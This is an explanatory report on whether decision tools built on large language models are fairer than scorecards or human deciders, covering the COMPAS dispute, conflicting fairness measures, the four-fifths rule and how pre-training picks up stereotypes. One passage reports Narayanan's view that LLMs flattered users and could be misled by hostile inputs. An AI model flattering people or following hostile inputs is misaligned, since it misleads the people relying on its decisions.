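# Fairness of decision tools built on large language models, compared with conventional tools and human decisions, and the role of training data

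## How decision tools learn and how their fairness is measured

Many banks, employers, courts and hospitals use decision tools to help them decide about large numbers of people. A conventional tool is a written rule, a points scorecard or a statistical model that scores each case. It does one job, and its makers usually build it from records of past cases. Newer tools rely on a large language model (LLM), the general-purpose text program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An organisation can give an LLM a CV or a loan file and ask for a decision. Researchers disagree over whether these decisions are fairer to groups such as women or ethnic minorities than those of a conventional tool or an unaided person. The disagreement is partly about what each decider has learned from and partly about the word "fair", which has several exact definitions that cannot all be met at once.

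### One application, three deciders

Suppose a warehouse worker applies for a car loan. The file lists the worker's income, two years in their current job, one missed card payment, and a postcode. It also includes a short letter explaining that the payment was missed during a hospital stay.

A loan officer who picks up this file can read the letter. The officer has also read the bank's policy, watched colleagues at work and seen some earlier borrowers fall behind. That experience with borrowers is limited, because the officer hears only about loans that the bank granted, often years afterwards, and never finds out which of the refused applicants would have repaid. The officer also has impressions of neighbourhoods, surnames and accents, formed over a lifetime, that nobody can list or remove.

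A conventional credit model learns from a table. Each row is a past customer, with columns for details such as income and missed payments, and a last column that records whether the customer repaid. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a public table of this kind with 30,000 customers. A fitting procedure such as logistic regression picks a weight for each of the other columns so that the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. For the warehouse worker, the model might return an 11% chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above a cut-off it chooses. The letter doesn't affect the prediction, because the table has no column for it.

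Such a model learns entirely from past records, which can misstate what it is meant to predict. A table of past hires shows whom managers chose, not who would have done the job well. A table of rearrests leaves out every crime that did not lead to an arrest. Statisticians call this mismatch label bias when it is worse for one group than for another. One example is a well-known health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness. Deleting the column for race does not cure label bias, and information about race can still enter the model through a proxy, a feature such as postcode that carries information about group membership.

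Developers train an LLM in two stages before it assesses a loan file. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a training corpus of web pages, books and other writing. The corpus will contain credit advice, news about defaults and many opinions about what sort of person can be trusted with money. In post-training, the developer uses demonstrations and feedback to steer the model towards approved behaviour, such as following instructions and avoiding openly prejudiced remarks. Neither stage may include any loan files that record the loan's outcome.

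The bank can use the finished model in three ways. Li and colleagues describe how users typically turn the row of the table into sentences and put them in a prompt. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only instructions and the new case. The bank can also add a few solved cases to the prompt, which doesn't change the model's internal weights. Or it can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on solved cases, up to the whole table. An LLM fine-tuned on the whole table has been trained on the same outcomes as the conventional model, in addition to its original training text.

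LLMs used zero-shot, meaning without examples of the task, can come close to the accuracy of a conventional tool. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 defendants from Florida who already had scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Earlier researchers had paid online workers to read a short description of each defendant and predict whether the person would commit another crime within two years, with twenty workers assessing each defendant. Mallari and colleagues put the same question to three LLMs. On average, the LLMs' accuracy was within two percentage points of that of COMPAS, although to the researchers' knowledge none had been trained for the task. However, the defendants' records have been public for years, so the LLMs' training data may have included some of the outcomes.

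### Identical cases and group results

The warehouse worker sees the same refusal whichever of these histories led to it, so fairness research mostly measures decisions. A researcher can test whether the decider would have treated the same file differently if the name on it had suggested another ethnic group, or check whether one group of applicants ends up with fewer loans. US employment law calls the first kind of unfairness disparate treatment and the second disparate impact. The law firm Ogletree describes disparate treatment as an employer intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more harshly on one group, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent.

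The standard test for unequal treatment is the correspondence audit. The auditor writes applications that match in every relevant respect, adds names or other details that signal different groups, sends them out and counts the replies. The callback gap is the difference between the groups, in percentage points, in the share of applications that advance. Because the applications differ only in the signal, a gap beyond chance must come from the signal. Economists have long run these audits as field experiments on human employers. The method is far cheaper with an LLM because the auditor can run one application through the model a thousand times with a different name each time.

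The same design prevents the audit from detecting unequal results. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 700, and 60% of one group and 30% of another reach that score, the second group will receive loans at half the rate of the first. The auditor will still find no gap, because files that differ only in group will get the same answer. COMPAS is a real example. It does not take race as an input, so an auditor who changed only the race on a defendant's file would find no gap and would miss what critics of COMPAS object to.

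The opposite error also happens. A manager who marks down every applicant from one group may still hire both groups at equal rates if that group's applicants are better qualified. The hiring rates would look fair, and only an audit would reveal the bias. A good result on one kind of test is therefore no evidence of a good result on the other.

### Measures of group results

Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, such as a loan, and Y = 1 means a deserving case, such as an applicant who would repay. G is the applicant's group, a or b. P( … | … ) is the share of cases meeting the condition after the bar that also meet the one before it.

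The selection-rate gap, which Li and colleagues call the statistical parity difference, compares how often each group gets the favourable decision:

selection-rate gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b) |

For the lender with the cut-off at 700, the gap is 30 percentage points. It does not involve Y, so anyone with a list of decisions can compute it, but it cannot show whether a lender is turning away good customers or facing real differences in ability to repay.

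The true-positive gap, or equal opportunity difference, looks only at deserving cases:

true-positive gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b) |

If 80% of the applicants who would repay get a loan in one group and 65% in the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. This measure is closer to what many people mean by fairness, but it requires knowing whether every applicant would repay, including those the bank refused, and a working lender doesn't have that information. Researchers usually use historical data in which the outcome is known for every case, so any label bias in the data affects their results.

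Calibration concerns the score that comes before the decision. Writing S for the score, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the condition that for every value s

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

Calibration requires that a score of 7 mean the same likelihood of the outcome in both groups. A loan officer who says only yes or no and an LLM that answers in one word give no score to check. The nearest equivalent for them is predictive parity, which requires that among the people placed in a given class, the same share in each group turns out to belong there.

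Adverse impact is the legal cousin of the selection-rate gap, with a ratio in place of a difference:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The usual threshold comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Under its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the EEOC (2024) generally regards a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Because the threshold applies to a ratio rather than a difference, a small gap can fall below it while a larger gap passes. An employer that hires 10% of one group and 7% of another has a gap of 3 points but a ratio of 0.70, which is below the threshold. Rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 points, but their ratio is 0.83, which is above it.

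The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can still defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, which means showing that it predicts or reflects performance in the job.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice within the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional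 reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines had pushed employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. Liability for disparate impact is in the statute, though, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims if the guidelines were rescinded. Researchers can also go on using four-fifths as a yardstick, whatever its legal status.

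### The COMPAS dispute

These measures might have interested only specialists without COMPAS, a tool that officials in many US states and localities consult on bail, sentencing and parole. It uses answers to a questionnaire to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to arrest records for the two years after scoring. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* classifies a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and gives the full counts by race, from which all the rates below are calculated.

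| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Marked higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Marked higher risk, among those not rearrested (false-positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Marked low risk, among those rearrested (false-negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those marked higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

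ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low risk. Since the favourable decision here is a low-risk label, the 21-point difference in false-positive rates is also the true-positive gap defined above.

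Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the conclusion outright in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its present brand, equivant. Its defence rests on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk label was followed by rearrest about equally often in both groups, so a judge could read the label the same way for any defendant. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper that argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, quotes the company's claim that a given score means roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

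Both sides read the same table correctly. Their conflict comes from arithmetic, so cleaner data would not have ended it, although the data do have flaws. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in the files that ProPublica built for the two-year analysis, and ProPublica itself estimated that just under 4% of its matches between scores and criminal records were wrong.

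Chouldechova showed this with an identity that takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that will be rearrested. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, here the share of those people whom the tool flags, and PPV the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are in fact rearrested. In a group of N people the tool makes TPR × p × N correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who will not be rearrested gives the false-positive rate:

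FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool predicts rearrest in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and has a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.6 in both. In the first group, 500 people will be rearrested, and the tool flags 300 of them. A PPV of 0.7 means it also flags about 129 of the other 500, a false-positive rate of 25.7%. In the second group, it correctly flags 120 of 200 people and wrongly flags about 51 of 800, a false-positive rate of 6.4%. People who will not be rearrested are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the tool has the same PPV and TPR in both.

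The tool could be required to have equal false-positive rates in both groups. To raise the second group's rate to 25.7% at the same TPR, it would have to wrongly flag about 206 people in that group, alongside the 120 it flags correctly. A flagged person would then have a 37% chance of rearrest in that group and a 70% chance in the other, a difference that Northpointe's defence was meant to rule out. Moving the cut-off does not solve the problem either. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates at a COMPAS cut-off of 7, which some critics of ProPublica had preferred.

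The problem is not peculiar to yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that serve as probabilities. They ask for calibration within each group, in the strict sense that of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome. They also ask that people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, call it y, and that people who will not have it get the same average score too, call it x. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of people with the outcome, so that, per head,

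p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x

If x and y are the same in both groups and p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a tool that comes close to meeting all three conditions must be close to one of these two special cases. The theorem does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of judges or an LLM as much as to COMPAS.

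Philosophers disagree about which measure should take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the question, because "alike" can mean alike in score or alike in later conduct. Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical measures that fairness requires, since without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Lily Hu replies that an imperfect tool calibrated for Black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King use the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of how much the decider cares about each group. In ProPublica's counts, that ratio is 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants.

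One problem with false-positive rates is that they depend on who else is in the group. If the police began to book many more low-risk people from one neighbourhood, the neighbourhood's false-positive rate would fall, even though the tool treated every defendant as before. The rate can still matter. Chouldechova shows that if flagged defendants receive a harsher penalty, the difference in expected penalty between groups is the difference in their flag rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag meant 30 days in jail and no flag meant release, then on ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not be rearrested would spend 6.4 days longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not. If a flag instead brought help, such as a place in a support programme, the same numbers would favour the group with more flags.

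### When one tool is "fairer" than another

A claim that an LLM is fairer than a scorecard or a loan officer is incomplete without a stated measure of fairness. In the worked example, one tool has equal predictive values across groups and the other has equal false-positive rates, so each is fairer than the other by one measure.

This does not mean that all tools are equally unfair, because the conflict shrinks as accuracy rises. If the base rates stay at 50% and 20% but the PPV rises to 0.95 and the TPR to 0.9 in both groups, the false-positive rates become 4.7% and 1.2%, and the gap between them drops from 19 points to less than 4. A much better predictor can therefore beat a poor one on several measures at once. A fairness figure means little without an accuracy figure, because a tool can have small gaps and no accuracy. For example, a lender that approves everybody has selection-rate and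 true-positive gaps of zero, but does not distinguish applicants who will repay from those who will default.

How often a tool's flags are right depends on the population as well as the tool. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines this using the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, which flags future violent offenders at 4.3 times the rate of other defendants. In Broward County, where 17.3% of defendants counted as violent reoffenders, 47% of the flags were right. At a base rate of 2%, which is more typical of violent rearrest before trial, only 8% of the same score's flags would be right. Testing an LLM on one set of applicants and a scorecard on another therefore cannot show which is fairer. A sound comparison requires testing both on the same cases, with the same outcome and a stated cut-off.

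The EEOC's guidelines contain a more workable standard for choosing between tools than any single formula. If two procedures serve the employer's purpose and are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. Applying this standard requires evidence of validity, which is easier to get for some deciders than for others. The maker of a conventional model can test it on rows held back from its training data. A bank that prompts an LLM zero-shot has no such data unless it collects some, and few loan officers have ever had their predictions scored.

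## Three views on whether LLM tools can be fairer

There are no scored track records for loan officers or zero-shot LLMs, so people who argue about which decides more fairly rely on general reasons. They hold roughly three views. Some think an LLM-based tool can be fairer than the conventional tool or person it replaces. Others have more trust in a small model built for one task, because people can check it. A third group thinks that comparing models misses what makes a decision just. Many of these writers were discussing other subjects, such as hiring software or interpreting statutes, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to the warehouse worker's loan.

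### The case for LLM tools

The optimists' argument goes like this:

1. A model that learns from recorded outcomes copies the errors in the record. An LLM used zero-shot has not learned from that record.
2. A fair decision often depends on circumstances that no column of a table holds, and an LLM can read about them.
3. An organisation can tell an LLM in plain words which standard to apply.
4. An auditor can run an LLM on thousands of altered copies of a case, which nobody can do with a person.
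5. Therefore an organisation that uses these advantages can decide more fairly with an LLM than with a model trained on a biased record, or with an unaided person.

The conclusion is about what an organisation can achieve if it makes the effort, so it does not justify, for example, a bank pasting loan files into a chatbot without any testing.

The point about testing is older than LLMs. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and legal scholar Cass Sunstein, starts from how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A manager who rejects a candidate can nearly always give a respectable reason, and may sincerely believe it. A court cannot check that reason by rerunning the decision with a different candidate.

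An algorithm leaves more to examine than a human decision does. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors separate the program that scores candidates from the procedure that builds it. An investigator can feed hypothetical candidates to the scoring program and see how the scores change. The investigator can also ask which outcome the builders chose to predict, which inputs they allowed, and which past cases they had the program learn from. Kleinberg and his co-authors think algorithms could be a positive force for equity, but only if the law makes companies keep the program and the records of how it was built, and hand them over.

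The original argument was about models trained on records, and only half of it applies to LLMs. A bank's auditor can test an LLM on any hypothetical applicant but cannot examine how it was built, because the developer rarely publishes the training data and was not building a credit model. The optimists therefore have to rely more on testing the model's behaviour than the original argument did.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the good that powerful AI might do, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei makes the bolder claim that AI could apply vague legal standards consistently. The law aims at impartiality, but many of its standards, such as "cruel and unusual punishment", are too vague to reduce to a formula. People have to interpret them, and they bring favouritism and prejudice when they do. Ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time but cannot handle a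 vague one. Amodei thinks AI could overcome both problems because it can make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. The essay suggests that AI could assist judges rather than replace them, and that researchers could study its training and look inside the model for hidden bias. Amodei also connects impartiality to ordinary moral intuition. Few people object to punishing those who hurt others, and he thinks people who accept this can easily accept that the punishment should be consistent.

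Consistency removes the injustice of decisions that depend on which officer opens the file, but it doesn't remove other kinds. For example, a consistent model could mark down every applicant from one neighbourhood by the same amount. A commentary from Thomson Reuters, the legal information company, accepts Amodei's view of AI's future capabilities for the sake of argument, but objects that impartiality does not guarantee justice.

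An LLM is unaffected by the bank's biased record only until the bank fine-tunes it on past loans. Even when used zero-shot, the model has learned from other records of how people treat one another in its training corpus.

Reading the whole file also has a drawback. The warehouse worker's letter explains that a hospital stay led to the missed payment, and a decider that can consider this may well reach a fairer answer. But the letter also shows how the worker writes, which may reveal their schooling and first language. The scorecard included neither the hospital stay nor these clues to the worker's background.

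### The case for small models

People who prefer small models begin from what an organisation can show, to a regulator or to itself:

1. An LLM learns about people from text that overrepresents some viewpoints and contains a good deal of prejudice.
2. Outsiders cannot inspect that text, and there is too much of it for anyone to read.
3. A guarantee of fairness needs a defined population, a defined decision and a list of protected groups. A general-purpose model comes with none of these.
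4. The maker of a small model can define all three, limit the inputs and test the result.
5. Therefore, where a small model can do the job, an organisation that has to show its decisions are fair should use one.

The first two premises come from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which appeared before ChatGPT, when the leading models included BERT and GPT-3. Bender and colleagues argued that large datasets of internet text overrepresent dominant viewpoints and encode biases that could harm marginalised people. They also warned of "documentation debt", where developers collect data faster than anyone can describe it, until the dataset is too large to document afterwards. They recommended curating and documenting datasets rather than taking in everything on the web.

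Developers instead used much larger corpora and focused on correcting the model's behaviour in post-training. The 2021 argument is still accurate about what goes into an LLM, but it was not about decisions on loan files, and it was made too early to cover this later post-training.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose LLM cannot be made fair even on a single measure. This is a stronger claim than the one researchers generally accept, which is that several fairness measures conflict with each other. Anthis and colleagues examine whether each method used to make conventional models fair would work on an LLM.

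The simplest method is to keep the sensitive attribute away from the model. Goldman Sachs defended the Apple Card this way, saying it did not base decisions on gender, after married couples noticed that wives got much lower credit limits than their husbands. A developer can at least delete the attribute's column from a table, but a text corpus has no such column, because nationality, sex and religion appear throughout ordinary sentences. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Cutting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the reason the trip was easy, which is that Alice could speak the language in Brazil. Less explicit signals are even harder to remove. For example, people of lower status tend to use "I" more often, and no editor could strip that from billions of pages.

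Deleting a column is a weak safeguard for a scorecard too, because other columns can act as proxies. But a scorecard has few columns, perhaps twenty, so an analyst can test how well each one predicts group membership. Nobody can make an equivalent list of the possible proxies in free text.

Group measures such as the true-positive gap raise a different difficulty because they depend on both the tool and the population. The lender with the cut-off at 700 had a selection-rate gap of 30 points, but the same rule would produce no gap in a town where half of each group reaches that score. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no non-trivial model can be fair across every population it might be used on. Makers of conventional tools deal with this by aiming for fairness in one population, such as the defendants in a single county. An LLM has no such target population because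 its training data is text rather than a list of people with their characteristics.

Two other definitions of fairness are also hard to apply to a model used for many tasks. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define similarity for each task, and a definition that works for borrowers is useless for patients. Counterfactual fairness requires that the model would give the same answer if the person had belonged to another group. Applying it requires a causal account of what else in that person's life would have been different, which is hard to produce even for one task.

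A developer might try to remove the unwanted associations from the model itself, but different tasks need different associations. A lender should ignore sex, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing every attribute that could be sensitive in some task would leave the model with too little information to be useful. For the lender, the developer would have to change how the model links sex to other facts, but only when it is assessing loans. Anthis and colleagues think current methods are too imprecise for this.

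Finally, components that are each fair can combine into an unfair tool. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to screen letters and a scorecard to screen tabular data, and lends only to applicants who pass both. Each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, and each screen passes 500 from each group, so neither screen has a selection-rate gap. If 400 people in the first group pass both screens but only 150 in the second do, the bank lends to 40% of the first group and 15% of the second.

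These arguments are good ones against a developer who claims that its model is fair in general. They are much weaker against a bank that uses one model, with one fixed prompt, to assess car loans in one region. That bank has a specific population, decision and list of protected groups, so it can measure gaps between the groups as it would for a scorecard. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluating LLMs in specific contexts. They also say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, so "impossibility" in their title has a looser meaning than in the theorem about conflicting measures. They allow that an LLM might one day obey a general instruction to enforce whatever fairness the context requires, which would make its flexibility an advantage. The bank still cannot rely on a guarantee from the developer and has to produce its own evidence of fairness.

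### The case against comparing models

A third group would find the whole discussion so far too narrow.

1. What happens to a person depends on an entire system: the policy, the staff who apply it, the chance to appeal and the consequences of the decision.
2. Fairness measures describe one component of that system.
3. A tool can do well on every measure and still predict nothing, leave people no way to challenge an error, or serve an unjust policy.
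4. Therefore a comparison of two tools on fairness measures cannot settle which would treat people more justly.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives the fullest version. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes writing it as an "exercise in disillusionment". Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people for crimes they might commit later, even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Some legal scholars think it never is, because the state owes every defendant the presumption that they can choose to obey the law. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but complains that the argument over error rates crowded out this question.

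Hiring software is the best example of a tool that may not work at all. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers check whether the products predict job performance. Some products score applicants on a recorded video, or on how long they wait before popping a balloon on a screen. Narayanan has called such tools elaborate random number generators. A random number generator would do very well in a bias audit because it would pass about the same share of each group, as a lender that approves everybody does.

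Narayanan thinks these tools do harm even when their results don't differ between groups, since applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will get a good result. Employers use them mostly to fill retail and call-centre jobs and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls on poorer people, and no fairness measure detects this, because each measure is applied to one tool at a time.

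Procedure matters as much as accuracy. During the 2010s the Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan counts this among the cases in which officials relied on flawed data and gave the accused no real chance to appeal. A smaller difference in results between groups would not have helped someone who was wrongly accused and could not get a hearing.

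Some disputes about fairness are entirely political. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and by Narayanan's account, white people were more than twice as likely as Black people to live in a chosen area. Nearly any answer to how much of that difference a retailer should have to make up fits some definition of fairness. Narayanan thinks the public has to settle the question through democratic politics, and that experts who try to settle it with a formula will meet resistance once people notice.

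Even using a better model can be a mistake. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help. Suppose an agency can afford 1,000 grants and 60% of them, or 600, reach families in need. If it spends a tenth of the budget on a better model, it can afford only 900 grants, and more than two-thirds of those must reach families in need for the agency to help more of them than before.

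Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, are similarly sceptical about LLMs in courts. They criticise a proposal by Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, who suggested in a 2024 case that judges might consult LLMs on what ordinary people mean by a word. The case was about whether the word "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. Supporters hope that consulting LLMs would leave less room for a judge's own preferences.

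Pruss and Allen accept that using an LLM to interpret laws might make judges more consistent, because their individual quirks would matter less if they all put the same prompt to the same model. But the engineers who built the model and the workers who rated its answers would then make choices that judges used to make, and litigants would find those choices even harder to see. Pruss and Allen also deny that there is a neutral fact about a law's meaning for the model to find. Courts ask what a *reasonable* reader would take a law to mean. Whether a rule against vehicles in the park covers a pushchair therefore depends on what counts as reasonable, which a survey of how people use the word "vehicle" can't determine.

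Pruss and Allen's last objection would apply even to a flawless model. A judge who flipped a coin would remove all personal bias from the verdict but would fail to do the job, which is to decide the case. A judge who hands the decision to an opinion poll, or to an LLM that imitates one, fails in the same way. They would therefore use an LLM as weak evidence about what the word "vehicle" means, but never let it decide whether the parent with the pushchair broke the rule.

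That objection depends on the constitutional role of a judge, which a loan officer does not have. The point about hidden choices applies better to lending, because a bank that asks an LLM whether an applicant is "trustworthy" has let somebody else decide what the word means.

### Replies

Optimists have a strong answer to the claim that small models are easier to check. A bank checks a scorecard by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. If the record is biased, so is the check, because the scorecard was trained to predict those same outcomes, and one that reproduces the errors exactly will appear perfectly accurate. The health-care algorithm that used costs as a stand-in for illness could have passed any test that compared its predictions with costs.

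Defenders of small models can answer that this is a reason to find a better outcome to train on, since a small model can learn from sound outcome data once somebody has collected it. They can add, correctly, that nobody can show the LLM is more accurate without such data. But a hospital that has to choose this year, with only cost data, still has to weigh a tool with a known fault against one whose faults it hasn't measured.

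They have a better reply on testing. An analyst who reads the weights of a simple scorecard knows what each input does for every possible applicant. Tests of an LLM cover only the cases the auditor thought to write, and small changes in wording can alter the answer. Pruss and Allen expect judges to go "LLM shopping", trying prompts and models until one agrees with them. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that the experimental results used to support LLMs as interpreters of law are brittle and often arbitrary. Swapping a name is also a weak test of counterfactual fairness because, as Anthis and colleagues point out, a person from another group would differ in more than what shows in the text.

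The optimists can concede most of this and compare LLM tools with loan officers instead. Even an imperfect test gives the tool a large advantage there, because nobody can test a loan officer even to that limited extent. The tool is at a disadvantage against a scorecard, which can be tested more thoroughly, unless the letters and other free text matter enough to make up for it.

Both camps can reply to the institutional critics that organisations have to use some method to make decisions. Where the policy and the right of appeal stay the same, the tool's errors determine who needs to appeal. Narayanan's own demand for evidence that hiring tools work requires comparing them with another method.

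Narayanan also offers some support for the optimistic view. Drawing on Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, Narayanan notes that a caseworker who meets an odd case uses it to refine their understanding of the policy, while a conventional algorithm applies the decision boundary it already has, sometimes with great confidence. Narayanan would like to see a "street-level algorithm" that could explain a decision to the person affected, correct its data when shown documents, advise a rejected borrower on what to change, and pass unfamiliar cases to a human. No scorecard could do any of that, and Narayanan expects LLMs to be part of any system that does. In August 2025 Narayanan judged such systems to be some way off, because LLMs flattered users, could be misled by hostile inputs, and sounded as if they understood policies better than they did. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that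 assessment needs rechecking.

Critics reply that appeals need staff, and organisations automate largely to save on staff. Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor have described vendors who sell full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. If an LLM could hear appeals, an agency might stop employing people to hear them.

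Researchers also disagree over whether officials should have to state their goals in advance. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors see it as a benefit that algorithms require someone to write down what the system is for, because this makes the trade-offs visible. Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom's 1959 article on "muddling through", which argued that administrators discover what they value by choosing between actual policies and cannot rank their values beforehand. LLMs complicate this disagreement because they don't require anyone to be specific. A bank can use its instructions to set a standard of fairness, but it can also write only "assess this applicant fairly" and still get an answer, with the model's training filling in the standard.

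### Should people and algorithms meet the same standard?

The optimists often complain of a double standard. A bank that drops a tool because it has a five-point gap, then goes back to loan officers with a ten-point gap, has made things worse in the name of fairness. A refused applicant loses the same loan whether a tool or an officer made the decision. The theorem about conflicting fairness measures isn't a reason to prefer people either, because it also applies to their decisions.

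Part of the double standard comes from differences in how easily bias can be measured. Narayanan observes that bias is fairly easy to quantify in a centralised automated system but hard to quantify in traditional ones, where decisions are scattered among many people. Critics therefore have figures for the tools but only suspicions about the staff, and this difference in evidence does little to show which is more biased.

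It is still reasonable to hold the software to a higher standard. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants they handle, and those applicants can try another bank. If several banks use the same LLM, an applicant may face the same bias at each of them. Software is also cheap to test, so an organisation has less excuse for not testing it.

Some writers find machine decisions lacking even when they are correct. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI could predict exactly how a good judge would rule and still be undesirable as a judge, because its answer would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. A defendant may feel entitled to a ruling that someone reached for reasons. The same claim seems less plausible for a borrower, since banks already refuse loans based on a weighted sum of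 factors.

The sensible position seems to be to judge human and automated decisions by the same standard for results, but to require more evidence from whoever can produce it easily. The four-fifths rule already applies a single standard, since it covers selection rates whether a person or a tool made the selections. A separate question is whether people should make some decisions regardless of the results, and the argument that they should is much stronger for courts than for lenders.

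### Where the views part on facts

Experiments will not settle some of these questions, such as whether a judge may delegate a ruling or how much past injustice a retailer should make up for. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

- *Does prejudice in the training text reach decisions about individual cases?* The preference for small models depends heavily on a yes. Post-training might block it, hide it, or push the model too far the other way.
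- *Do tests on altered cases predict how an LLM behaves in use?* If a new prompt or a longer CV can reverse the result, the optimists lose their main advantage over human decision-makers.
- *On the same cases, with sound outcomes, which tool has the smaller gaps at a given level of accuracy?* Letters and notes would have to improve an LLM's decisions by enough to justify giving up a model that an analyst can read.
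- *How biased are the people whom the tool would replace?* An LLM with a measurable fault could still be a large improvement on them, or a step backwards.
- *Do staff follow the tool's advice, and does anyone hear appeals?* If officials override it for some groups and not for others, the institutional critics are right that the model's own figures reveal little about who gets the loan.

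## What the pre-training text teaches a model about social groups

Researchers have good evidence that language models learn prejudice from their training corpus, and that they learn it early. A model could then carry that prejudice into a lending or hiring decision. Researchers know much less about which changes to the corpus would prevent models from learning it, or whether those changes would make decisions fairer.

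### How predicting words picks up associations

During pre-training, the model processes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This process repeats for billions or trillions of tokens.

Suppose a corpus has 100 passages that begin "the nurse said that", of which 80 continue with "she" and 20 with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the remaining 1 − q, its average penalty is

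−(0.8 × log q + 0.2 × log(1 − q))

The model's prediction loss is smallest when q, the probability it gives to "she" when the text refers to a nurse, is 0.8. A model that gave each pronoun 50% would predict the corpus less well, so training would push it towards 80%. Training teaches the model grammar and the capital of France in the same way, without distinguishing knowledge from stereotypes. The 80% is the share of "she" among these pronouns in the corpus, which may differ from the real share of women among nurses.

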